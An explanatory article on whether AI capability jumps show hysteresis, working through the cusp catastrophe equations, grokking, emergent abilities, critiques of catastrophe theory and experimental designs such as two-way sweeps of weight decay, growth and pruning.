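# Hysteresis and the cusp catastrophe in AI capability jumps

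## Sudden jumps, path dependence and danger thresholds

A system has hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. It jumps to a new state at one setting as conditions change, and returns at a different setting when they change back. Between the two settings, it keeps whichever state it already had. The cusp catastrophe is the simplest mathematical model in which a smooth response turns into jumps of this kind. Both ideas are relevant to AI because some abilities of AI systems appear abruptly as developers build larger models. A capability jump, meaning a large rise in a measured ability over a small increase in scale or training, looks at first sight like the sudden reversal of a magnet.

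Suppose a developer finds that its largest model can do something dangerous that the previous one could not, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The developer might release a slightly smaller model instead, train another by a different route, or cut the model back until it loses the ability. If ability rises along one steep curve, a model just below the jump lacks the ability, and going back below the jump removes it. But if the jump has hysteresis, a network that has crossed it may keep the ability under conditions in which a new network would never acquire it.

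A case from April 2026 comes close to this. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so capable at cyberattack that it first gave access only to selected partners, who used it to secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes attacks. The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker, and the startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A smaller model might therefore be safe when it comes to writing attacks but not when it comes to finding flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute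 also found a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving fast. Neither Epoch AI's review nor the Institute's evaluation is evidence about path dependence, because neither ran the process backwards.

### Training and scale

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength called a weight. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the parameters start as random numbers and that an automatic procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs come closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes the model's abilities into the parameters by hand. A training run is one complete execution of the automatic procedure.

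The procedure needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss on one word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on it; at one tenth the loss is 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

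new w = w − η (gradient of the loss + λw)

Here w stands for the weights and η for the step size. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and the developer chooses its strength λ. Weight decay matters later because a researcher can raise and lower λ during training.

Computing the exact gradient over all the data would be slow, so most programs estimate it from a small random sample at each step. The random variation in these estimates is called the noise of gradient descent. The starting weights and the order of the data are also random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so runs with different seeds produce different networks even if every other setting is the same.

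"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that none of these captures scale fully. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, yet the two models took similar amounts of compute to train. A developer who promises a "slightly smaller" model therefore has to specify which quantity shrinks. Size also explains less of recent progress than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains now come increasingly from post-training (further training after the initial run) and from extra compute at the time of use.

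### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET observes that this definition doesn't include suddenness or unpredictability, though the paper's argument relies on both. Loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, while performance on individual tasks can stay near chance over a wide range of scales and then rise.

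A much-cited example of a sudden jump is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, but improved only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. Some of these jumps may be products of the scoring method. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, leaves open whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer score should count as emergent.

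The 2022 evidence suggests that developers can't rely on a smaller model being safe. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while Google's PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion parameters and less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and a different architecture as possible reasons, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much. The model size needed for an ability also tends to fall once people know that the ability is possible. For example, one method of teaching models to follow instructions at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour with 11 billion.

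These comparisons show that a model's data and design matter, but they do not show path dependence. Path dependence means that history makes a difference even under equal conditions, and PaLM and GPT-3 differed in data and design as well as history. The scaling graphs do not show it either, because each point is a separate model and no network moved along the curve in either direction.

### Grokking

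Abrupt gains also occur inside a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to a network's sudden success on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on simple tables of operations, such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network saw half of the division table, with every number replaced by an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the other half.

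The network had nearly perfect accuracy on the training half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the hidden half, it showed very little sign of success until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues ran this example without weight decay to show how late the change can come. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried. On a related task, when the network saw 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50%.

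Grokking is clearest in such toy problems. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a weaker form and with a somewhat altered set-up. Researchers still dispute its cause. *Omnigrok* attributes the delay to a mismatch between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones. A more recent paper, cited in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of how researchers measure grokking, explains it as noise-driven escape from a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. If that account is right, grokking contains one of the ingredients of hysteresis. The delay alone does not establish this, because the experimenters held the settings constant and never tested what happens when a change is reversed.

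### Hysteresis and what resembles it

A furnace with its thermostat set to 70 °F comes on when the house cools to 68 °F and goes off when it warms to 72 °F. At 70 °F the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house has been warming or cooling. Dennis Bernstein, an engineer, uses this example in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007). The temperature of the house is the control parameter, which changes slowly and from outside, and the furnace is the state variable, which responds. Morris's *What is Hysteresis?* describes the general case as a relay with centre s and offset r. The relay switches one way at s + r and the other way at s − r, and between the two its state depends on the past. For the thermostat, s is 70 and r is 2.

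Hysteresis requires bistability, meaning two or more stable states under the same conditions. If each setting has only one stable state, a system with time to settle reaches that state regardless of its history. Bistability often arises from feedback. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* (del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues, 2024), a review of switches in living cells, models a molecule whose active form promotes its own production. Switching the molecule on takes a stronger stimulus than keeping it on. If the feedback is strong enough, the switch becomes irreversible and the molecule stays active even with no stimulus. This would be the worst case for a dangerous AI ability, because no amount of scaling back would remove it.

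A steep curve can look like a jump without any such memory. Biologists often describe steep responses with the Hill function, response = sⁿ / (Kⁿ + sⁿ), where s is the stimulus, K is the stimulus that gives half the full response, and n is the steepness. Raising the response from 10% to 90% requires multiplying s by 81^(1/n), which is 81 when n = 1. In a model of oxygen binding to haemoglobin, del Olmo and colleagues obtain n = 3.4 when the last binding step is 100 times more favourable than the first, which reduces the factor to about 3.6. That rise would look like a jump on a plot with a wide scale, but each stimulus still has exactly one response, and lowering the stimulus retraces the curve.

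Delay is harder to rule out. If you push a weight on a damped spring back and forth and plot its position against the force, you get a loop, because the position lags behind the force. The loop narrows as you push more slowly, and in the limit it closes to a line. If you slide a book back and forth across a desk, the loop stays open, because friction takes energy however slowly the book moves. Bernstein reserves the word hysteresis for a loop that remains as the change becomes ever slower. An experimenter could easily mistake a delay like the one in grokking for hysteresis, for example by lowering a control parameter and testing the network after 10,000 steps when it needed a million to respond.

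A sweep can also be too slow to show hysteresis. Morris notes that heat can change a material's magnetisation while the applied field stays constant, and that under very slow change the magnetisation can approach a single curve with no loop. A sweep has to be slow compared with the time a system takes to settle within a state, but fast compared with the time it takes to leave that state by chance.

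Chance differences between runs can also look like path dependence. Two networks with the same settings but different seeds may end with different abilities. If one came from an upward sweep and the other from a downward sweep, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of direction. Even in a bistable system, random fluctuations can flip the state with no change in the control parameter. *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* (Krishnamurthy, Smith and colleagues, 2007) shows this in a model of a cellular switch. To separate chance from path dependence, an experimenter can run a two-way sweep over many seeds. For each seed, the experimenter raises a control parameter step by step and then lowers it, keeping the same network throughout, and then checks across all the runs whether the direction of the sweep predicts the state better than the seed does.

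### Thresholds and the order of the tests

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If an ability can outlast the conditions that produced it, a rule that relaxes those safeguards as soon as a model shrinks below its former size may do so too early.

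Someone judging a particular jump should start with the cusp model, which specifies the pattern to look for. They should then determine what the developer is varying and whether scale can act as a control parameter at all. Next, they should check that the jump is real rather than a product of the scoring, and that two states exist under the same conditions. If the jump passes both checks, two-way sweeps are worth running, first of weight decay and then of the amount of training data. The last step is to try reversing the change in practice, by testing smaller models and by trying to remove an ability from a model that already has it.

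## The cusp model and how it produces hysteresis

The cusp model has one state variable, x, and two control parameters, a and b. A strip of card held between two fingers is an example: a is the force pushing its middle up or down, b is the force squeezing its ends, and x is how far the middle moves. If you squeeze gently, the card stays flat, and a push on the middle bends it smoothly. If you squeeze hard, the card buckles upwards or downwards. A card that has buckled upwards bends only a little at first as you press down, then suddenly snaps downwards and stays there when you let go.

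In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), the mathematician Christopher Zeeman uses this model to explain how beams buckle. He calls b the splitting factor because raising it pushes the two states further apart. He calls a the normal factor, which is also known as the asymmetry factor because it favours one state over the other.

### The equations

Each value of x has a potential V, whose shape depends on a and b:

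V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

You can picture V as the height of a landscape, and the system as a ball that rolls downhill with so much friction that it stops at the bottom of a valley. Gradient descent works much the same way, with the loss as the height. Changing a or b reshapes the landscape, but in the model this happens slowly enough that the ball has time to settle.

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means where the derivative of V is zero:

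x³ − bx − a = 0

This equation usually has one real solution or three. A single solution is the bottom of the only valley. If there are three, the outer two are valley bottoms and the middle one is the top of the ridge between them, where the slightest push sends the ball down one side or the other. The second derivative, 3x² − b, is positive at a valley bottom and negative at the top of the ridge.

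A valley disappears when it merges with the ridge. At that point the second derivative is zero as well, so x = ±√(b/3). Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives a = ±(2b/3)√(b/3), and squaring both sides gives 27a² = 4b³. The system therefore has two stable states wherever 27a² is less than 4b³. On a plot of a against b, two curves of folds bound this region and meet in a sharp point, or cusp, at a = b = 0.

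### A sweep with a jump and a sweep without one

Let b = 3. The condition becomes 27a² < 108, so two stable states exist when a lies between −2 and 2. If a starts at −3, where the only stable state is x ≈ −2.10, and rises slowly, x also rises gradually and reaches −1 when a = 2. The equilibrium equation is then (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The low valley has just merged with the ridge at x = −1, so x jumps to 2.

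As a falls again, x does not jump at a = 2, because the high valley is still there. The valley lasts until a = −2, where the equation is (x − 1)²(x + 2) = 0 and x jumps from 1 to −2. The two jumps happen at values of a that are four units apart.

| a | x, with b = 3 and a rising | x, with b = 3 and a falling | x, with b = −1, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −1.21 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.68 |
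| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.21 |

At a = 1, both x ≈ −1.53 and x ≈ 1.88 are stable. Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs can also have two stable states under the same conditions, so predicting what a dog will do requires knowing its recent history as well as its present mood.

With b = −1 there is no jump. The second derivative, 3x² + 1, is always positive, so the potential has one valley and no ridge, and x follows the same curve whether a rises or falls. The curve can still be steep enough to pass for a jump. Its slope at a = 0 is −1/b, which is 1 when b = −1 and 100 when b = −0.01. The same system can respond smoothly at one value of b and abruptly at another, so a smooth response in one experiment does not rule out hysteresis under other settings.

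Path dependence can also occur without a jump. Suppose a system starts at a = −3 and b = 3. If a rises directly to 1, x ends at −1.53. If instead b first falls to −1, then a rises to 1, and then b returns to 3, x moves smoothly to 1.88. Zeeman notes that a liquid can likewise turn into a gas without boiling if its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point. A developer who watched only for jumps could miss this kind of change.

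Sweeping b up and down gives a different pattern from sweeping a. A system at a = 1, b = 3 and x = −1.53 is in the low state. As b falls, that state disappears at b ≈ 1.89, and x jumps from −0.79 to 1.59. Raising b back to 3 takes x to 1.88, and no further sweep of b at this value of a will return the system to the low state.

If a is close to zero, small differences in a decide the outcome. Raising b from −1 to 3 takes x to about 1.73 when a = 0.01 and to about −1.73 when a = −0.01. Zeeman calls this divergence. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds might separate in a similar way.

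### The delay rule and the Maxwell rule

The sweep at b = 3 used the delay rule, under which a system leaves a state only when that state disappears. Under the Maxwell rule, the system moves as soon as another valley is deeper. The two valleys are equally deep at a = 0, where V = −2.25 in both, so the system jumps at a = 0 in both directions. It still jumps between −1.73 and 1.73, but there is no hysteresis.

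Zeeman points out that water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature for a given pressure, as the Maxwell rule requires. But with care, an experimenter can heat liquid water well past its boiling point before it turns to steam, or cool the vapour below the point where it normally condenses. The water is then metastable and comes closer to following the delay rule.

Noise moves a system from the delay rule towards the Maxwell rule, because random pushes can carry the ball over the ridge before its valley disappears. If the noise has strength D and is weak compared with the height of the ridge, the average wait before an escape is roughly

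wait ≈ (2π / √(c₁c₂)) × exp(height of ridge above valley / D)

where c₁ and c₂ are the sizes of the second derivative in the valley and on the ridge. The exponential matters most, since a modest change in height can change the wait enormously. Take b = 3 and D = 0.25. At a = 0 the ridge stands 2.25 above each valley, and the average wait is about 12,000 units of time. At a = 1 the ridge is only 0.78 above the low valley but 4.23 above the high one. The system leaves the low state after about 44 units on average and the high state after about 31 million.

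The speed of the sweep therefore affects where the jump happens. If a rises from 0 to 2 in 10 units of time, the system will usually still be in the low state at a = 1, but if the same rise takes 10,000 units, it will usually have left by then. An even slower sweep, by a wide margin, gives the system time to cross in both directions, and it spends most of its time in the deeper valley. At a = 0.2, it is in the high state about 94% of the time. The average over many systems is a steep curve centred on a = 0, and it is the same whether a rises or falls.

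Only the delay rule gives the full loop, from −2 to 2 in this example. Under the Maxwell rule, a developer could remove a dangerous ability by returning the parameter *a* to the setting where the ability appeared.

### Landau's theory of phase transitions

Physicists used the same potential long before catastrophe theory. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau described changes of state with a free energy, a quantity that a system at a fixed temperature tends to minimise. For a simple magnet, in suitable units, it is

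F = m⁴/4 + (T − T_c)m²/2 − hm

Here m is the magnetisation, T the temperature, T_c the critical temperature and h the external magnetic field. This is the cusp potential with x = m, a = h and b = T_c − T, so cooling the magnet raises b.

The model has two phase transitions. Below the critical temperature, reversing the field flips the magnet's direction. This is a first-order transition in a, with two coexisting states, and it shows hysteresis if the magnet follows the delay rule.

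Cooling the magnet with no field gives a second-order transition in b. The magnetisation is zero until b = 0 and then grows as √b, to 0.1 at b = 0.01 and 0.2 at b = 0.04, so the onset is sharp but there is no jump. When the magnet is warmed, the strength of the magnetisation follows the same curve back, although its direction may depend on chance or history. Even a weak field turns the sharp onset into a smooth rise. A "phase transition" reported in a neural network may therefore have no hysteresis.

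Some first-order transitions need a free energy with a sixth power. Take

V = x⁶/6 − x⁴/2 + rx²/2

with r in the role of temperature and no external field. When r is between 0 and 1, there are three stable states: x = 0 and one on either side. If r falls from a high value, x stays at 0 until r = 0 and then jumps to 1.41 or −1.41. If r rises again, x keeps its new state until r = 1, where it drops from a size of 1 to 0. The Maxwell rule would put both jumps at r = 0.75.

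This hysteresis does not come from the cusp potential, which never has more than two stable states and gives no loop when b is swept with a = 0. Zeeman places the sixth-power potential in a larger family called the butterfly, which has four control parameters. A loop from sweeping one parameter is good evidence of hysteresis, but it does not identify the model that produced it.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a small neural network that shows both orders of transition. The network had a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other words in a text when it processes each one. It learned to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. They derived a function that plays the role of the potential, with the amount of training data as the control parameter. In softmax attention, the standard kind, this function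 has two minima, which become equally deep at about 300 training sequences. The deepest minimum then switches from weak to strong copying, and the loss drops abruptly. Linear attention, a simplified kind, has a second-order transition to weighing all positions equally, then shifts smoothly towards copying. The phase transition also appeared when they trained networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

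The theory identifies the attention pattern that the data and the network's structure favour most, regardless of whether training reaches it. This is effectively the Maxwell rule, so it predicts where a jump occurs but not a hysteresis loop. The two coexisting minima would allow hysteresis if training stayed in the shallower one. But Lavie and colleagues note that training moves through the space of weights and doesn't follow the slope of their function, so the picture of a ball rolling downhill does not directly apply.

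### Thom's theorem and its conditions

The cusp became famous because of a theorem by the French mathematician René Thom about processes that minimise or maximise a smooth function and have no more than four control parameters. Thom showed that the places where the equilibria of these processes merge or disappear can have only seven basic shapes, which he called the elementary catastrophes. With two control parameters, only folds and cusps occur. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (J. Barkley Rosser, 2003) credits Hassler Whitney with discovering both shapes in 1955, and Bernard Malgrange and John Mather with rigorously proving the theorem in the 1960s.

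The theorem can apply to systems that are complicated inside. Zeeman observes that even when x summarises the states of billions of neurons, all changing at once, one can still choose a single variable that shows the fold or cusp. This makes the model attractive for neural networks with billions of weights, though several conditions limit its use.

The cusp model requires a potential. Plain gradient descent with weight decay on fixed data has one, because each update is a downhill step on the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Actual training meets this condition less well, because random sampling of the data adds noise and optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight.

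The potential must also be typical, meaning that a slight change to it leaves the shape of the equilibria the same. The number of control parameters must be small. Rosser gives eleven types of catastrophe for up to five parameters, and the list becomes infinite with more than five.

Finally, the theorem only describes the equilibria near the point where they merge, after a smooth change of coordinates. It doesn't guarantee that the cubic equation holds far away. The quantities that an experimenter controls also don't have to be a and b. In Zeeman's model of a dog, the control parameters are rage, which pushes the dog towards attack, and fear, which pushes it towards flight, so a corresponds roughly to rage minus fear, and b to rage plus fear. Weight decay might likewise affect both a and b, so that a sweep of weight decay would cross the cusp at an angle.

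### Zeeman's applications and his critics

Zeeman applied the cusp beyond physics, to territorial fish, quarrels, self-pity, declarations of war and stock-market crashes. He wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect, a catastrophe must describe the process. This claim goes further than the theorem. He acknowledged in the same article that some systems settle into repeating cycles rather than fixed states, and that the seven elementary catastrophes do not cover jumps between cycles.

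The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard. In Zeeman's account, threat and cost are the control parameters, and a nation's behaviour ranges from surrender to full attack. Sussmann and Zahler objected that the catastrophes in such models only restate the fact that discontinuities exist. The objection is strong against the war model as Zeeman presents it, because he infers the cusp from the observation that opinion splits into two camps and then uses the cusp to explain sudden surrender or attack, without measuring a potential or either control parameter.

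Zeeman's models could be worse when he used numbers. He fitted a cusp to the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison in England, measuring "alienation" by adding punishments and segregation, and "tension" by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper. Rosser, who otherwise defends catastrophe theory, thinks most of this criticism was valid.

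Sussmann and Zahler also argued that any surface can fit a set of points, so local data can never confirm the shape of the whole surface. Rosser replied that this would rule out testing any nonlinear model, and that statisticians have developed methods for fitting a cusp. The objection still has some force when the data cover only a narrow range, as they do when the evidence for a jump comes from a handful of models.

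Other criticisms look weaker now than when they were made. In Zeeman's model of the stock market, buyers who know the true value of a share stabilise prices, while speculators who follow trends make crashes possible. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the speculators did not have rational expectations. Rosser considers this misguided, and notes that economists came to accept the idea of such traders after the crash of October 1987. Supporters of the theory also complained at the time about the quality of the 1977 article, and Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, refers readers to letters in *Nature* that pointed out its errors and misquotations.

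According to Rosser, the mathematician John Guckenheimer pointed out as early as 1973 that time cannot be a control parameter in these models, because the potential must stay fixed while the system settles. Thom answered that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that includes time, but Rosser notes that the condition this requires is very difficult to check in practice. Guckenheimer's point applies to grokking, because a jump on a graph of accuracy against training steps is a jump in time. The graph alone therefore cannot show a cusp.

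Many social systems also have no known potential. The economist Yves Balasko concluded that this would restrict proper uses of the theory in economics. Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested that a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system settles, might be used instead, though a purely qualitative model gives no way to show that one exists. By 1983 Thom had conceded that the main criticism of the models' practical value was essentially right, but he defended the theory as a way to understand and classify similar situations. *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, a later defence, also accepts that the practical results are limited and argues for the theory's philosophical importance.

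The most important criticism for AI is that a jump alone does not show a cusp. A steep curve with one stable state can look the same on a graph, as can a jump under the Maxwell rule or from a sixth-power potential. Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp: two modes of behaviour, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible range between the modes, and divergence. He treated a process with more than one of these signs as a candidate for the model.

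The equations also allow a stricter test. Under the delay rule, the two jumps occur at values of a that are (4b/3)√(b/3) apart, which is 4 when b = 3 and 0.5 when b = 0.75. An experimenter who can vary a second control parameter should see the loop shrink according to this formula near the cusp point and then close, leaving a smooth curve.

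## Decide what is being varied: whether scale can act as a control parameter

A magnet in a laboratory suits the cusp model well because the experimenter can raise the external field and lower it again, uses the same piece of iron throughout, and can let it settle before each reading. Scale, as developers normally change it, fails five requirements of the model. Developers can fix some of these failures by changing one network in place instead of training a new one at each size.

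### Five requirements

Hysteresis requires one system that keeps its state while conditions change. A typical scaling curve connects results from separately trained networks, so it cannot show hysteresis, however steep it is. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) illustrates the proper procedure with a simulated self-regulating system. Within one run of 30,000 steps, a target rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and then fell back, with no reset at the turning point.

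A scaling curve cannot rule out hysteresis either. In the cusp model with b = 3, sweeping a up and back down gives a loop between a = −2 and a = 2. But if you start a new system at x = 0 for each value of a, it settles in the high state when a is positive and the low state when a is negative. The plot then shows a single jump at a = 0 and no loop. Comparisons of finished models have the same limit. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that a measure of dimension in legal reasoning falls by 45% between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and likens the change to a physical phase transition. Because these are separate models, the comparison cannot show whether a single system would follow different paths as its scale increased and decreased.

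A control parameter also has to be adjustable in both directions. Training compute and the amount of text a network has seen are running totals, so they can only increase. A developer can remove some of a network's parameters, but the resulting network depends on which ones are removed. Weight decay is a true control parameter, which a developer can raise or lower during training.

For scale to act as a control parameter, the system must settle at each scale. Developers usually stop training when the budget runs out, often while the loss is still falling, so a point on a scaling curve partly reflects how long they trained the model. Training time cannot serve as the control parameter instead, for the reason Guckenheimer gave. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) found an abrupt change in word statistics while a model with 3.6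 million parameters learned from Shakespeare's text. They plotted the change against training steps, so it is a jump over time.

A network does not always settle with more training. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, applies gradient descent to the function (u² − 1)²/4, which is the cusp potential with a = 0 and b = 1 plus a constant. The valley bottoms are stable only if the step size is below 1. As the step size increases beyond that, u alternates between two values, then four, and eventually moves chaotically. Near a step size of 1.6, it hops between the valleys. Real networks often train close to this kind of stability limit.

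The starting point of a sweep can also affect when a jump happens. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs in which a training setting R was raised by 0.003 per step through a point of instability. A run that started at R = 0.1 left the stable state at 1.115, while a run that started at 0.9 left at 1.020. The run from 0.1 was longer, so a small disturbance had more time to shrink and then took longer to grow back. The formula for very slow sweeps gives 1.118 and 1.029, so slowing down does not remove the difference. A late jump during an upward sweep is therefore not enough to show a fold.

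The cusp model also needs a potential in the measured variable. Training moves downhill on the loss, which is a different quantity from a score on cyberattack tasks. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds that the loss of eight Pythia models follows a single power law in parameter count, to within about 0.8%, with no visible transition. The paper reports a transition in how the models' abilities vary together, and concludes that two models with the same loss can differ in this respect. If that is right, the loss alone does not determine the state.

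One could define a potential for ability at each score x as the lowest loss of any network with that score. A ridge in this curve would be a real barrier, because a network whose score changes continuously has to pass through the ridge to get from one side to the other. But computing the curve would require a search over all possible networks, and training need not follow it. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) instead recommends a state variable that measures whether the network has learned a specific structure that several abilities depend on.

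Giving ability its own equation does not guarantee hysteresis. In a theory by Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, ability S feeds back on itself. In the simplest version, it settles where

S = 1 − exp(−ΓS)

Here Γ is the strength of the feedback. Up to Γ = 1, the only solution is S = 0. Above 1, S = 0 is unstable and there is one stable positive solution, about 0.18 at Γ = 1.1 and 0.80 at Γ = 2. Ability has a sharp onset but only one stable state at each value of Γ, so if Γ were lowered, ability would fall along the same curve it rose on. Li and Lu find a fold and hysteresis in a separate variable, the effectiveness of human control over the system. The theory is speculative, and they have not measured either variable in a deployed system.

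Finally, the cusp model assumes that only a few controls matter. A larger model usually also has more layers, more data and a different learning rate, and successive generations differ even more. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer Qwen increased its training text from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), fine-tuned on more than a million examples and added several stages of reinforcement learning. If capability jumped between generations, we could not tell from the jump alone which change caused it. Changing several controls together could even take a model around the cusp point and into the other state without a jump.

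### Carrying one network up and down

The comparison with a physical control is strongest when developers modify a network they already have. Five common methods do this to different degrees.

| Method | What the developer does | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Resumes general training on more text | Raises the share of one kind of text, such as code | Lowers that share, though the network has already seen the text |
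| Fine-tuning | Trains the network further for a particular task or behaviour | Raises a training setting | Lowers the setting and trains on from the same weights |
| Growth | Adds units or layers to a trained network | Makes the network larger | Needs pruning |
| Pruning | Removes weights, units or layers from a trained network | Needs growth | Makes the network smaller |
| Distillation | Trains a small network on a large one's outputs | Would need a student larger than its teacher | Passes behaviour to a smaller network |

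Growing a network and then pruning it comes closest to a two-way sweep of size. A developer could widen a network from 512 to 1,024 units per layer in steps, then narrow it again, training at each width until the loss stopped changing. The developer would then compare it with new networks of the same widths, given the same total training. If the narrowed network kept an ability that the new ones never acquired, the ability would depend on the path taken to that width. Pruning would not exactly undo growth, because the original units would have changed while the extra ones were present.

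Distillation carries over less of the original network's state, because the student often starts from random weights and the teacher influences it only through the teacher's outputs. If the student kept a dangerous ability, that would show that the ability can survive a reduction in size, but not that one network had stayed in the same state.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports hysteresis in fine-tuning. The experimenters used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its original version. One group of runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200, and ended with worse logic scores than the first. With five pairs of runs, a t-test gave p = 0.032 and a rank test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value the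 rank test can give with five pairs.

The two groups ended at the same β, but one had twice as much training. The extra steps could have caused the damage regardless of β. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations, and showing a loop would require a sweep in both directions.

Early training can also have lasting effects on a network that don't show in its behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different early training were later trained under the same conditions. Their behaviour converged, but their internal representations still carried traces of the earlier training, even in a test with 50,000 updates. The paper calls this "persistent training-history dependence" rather than hysteresis, because hysteresis can imply a loop that a cyclic experiment would reveal. An evaluation that measured only task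 scores would miss the difference in representations.

### A cusp in a mixture-of-experts router

A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Sometimes the router sends almost all tokens to one expert. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) derives a cusp for a router with two experts.

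Each time the router chooses an expert, that expert's score rises, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. Both scores also decay. If y is the difference between the scores, its average behaviour is

rate of change of y = k tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where k is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay, T is a temperature that makes the choice more random, and h is an outside preference for one expert. The equation has a potential:

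V = γy²/2 − 2kT log cosh(y/2T) − hy

Near y = 0, this has the shape of the cusp potential, where h is the normal factor and k/2T − γ is the splitting factor. The cusp point is at k = 2γT and h = 0.

With k = 4 and γ = T = 1, two stable states exist for h between about −1.07 and 1.07. At h = 0, one expert or the other receives about 98% of the tokens. Kiselev simulated slow sweeps of h in both directions at these values and found that the two sweeps gave different loads at the same h. This hysteresis loop widened as k rose. When Kiselev added a force against the busier expert, the loop shrank and almost closed near the predicted point, as a cusp requires.

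The state variable is how work is divided between the experts, and the controls are router settings, so this is not a capability jump. Without an outside preference for either state, the two are mirror images, and swapping the experts' roles does not necessarily change what the whole model can do.

Load can still affect ability. Kiselev trained a two-expert network on small images of handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell as h pushed the work towards one expert. The effect depended on the experts being small, with only four units in their middle layer, because a wide enough expert can do the whole task alone and the imbalance then hardly matters. The experiment did not test for a hysteresis loop in accuracy. Routers that make all-or-nothing choices may also get stuck in a way that an ordinary fold does not describe, because an expert that receives no tokens can become practically impossible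 to revive.

### Cusps in language-model feedback

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found cusps in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, while it read its own output. Normally, a program picks one token from the model's predictions and adds it to the text. Jones's program instead averages the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back after the same fixed prompt. This average, a vector of 896 numbers, is the state variable. The control parameters are the temperature and the strength α of a steering vector, a fixed vector that the program adds to the model's internal activations.

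The loop may settle into repeating text or wander chaotically. Jones used interval arithmetic, which keeps strict bounds on rounding errors, to prove that two stable loops exist at one setting. One repeats "is it", and the other repeats "The existence" with blank lines between. The starting state determines which one appears. Jones also ran sweeps that began each setting from the final state at the neighbouring one. Together with runs from fixed starts, these produced both families of text at 9,675 of 49,152 settings.

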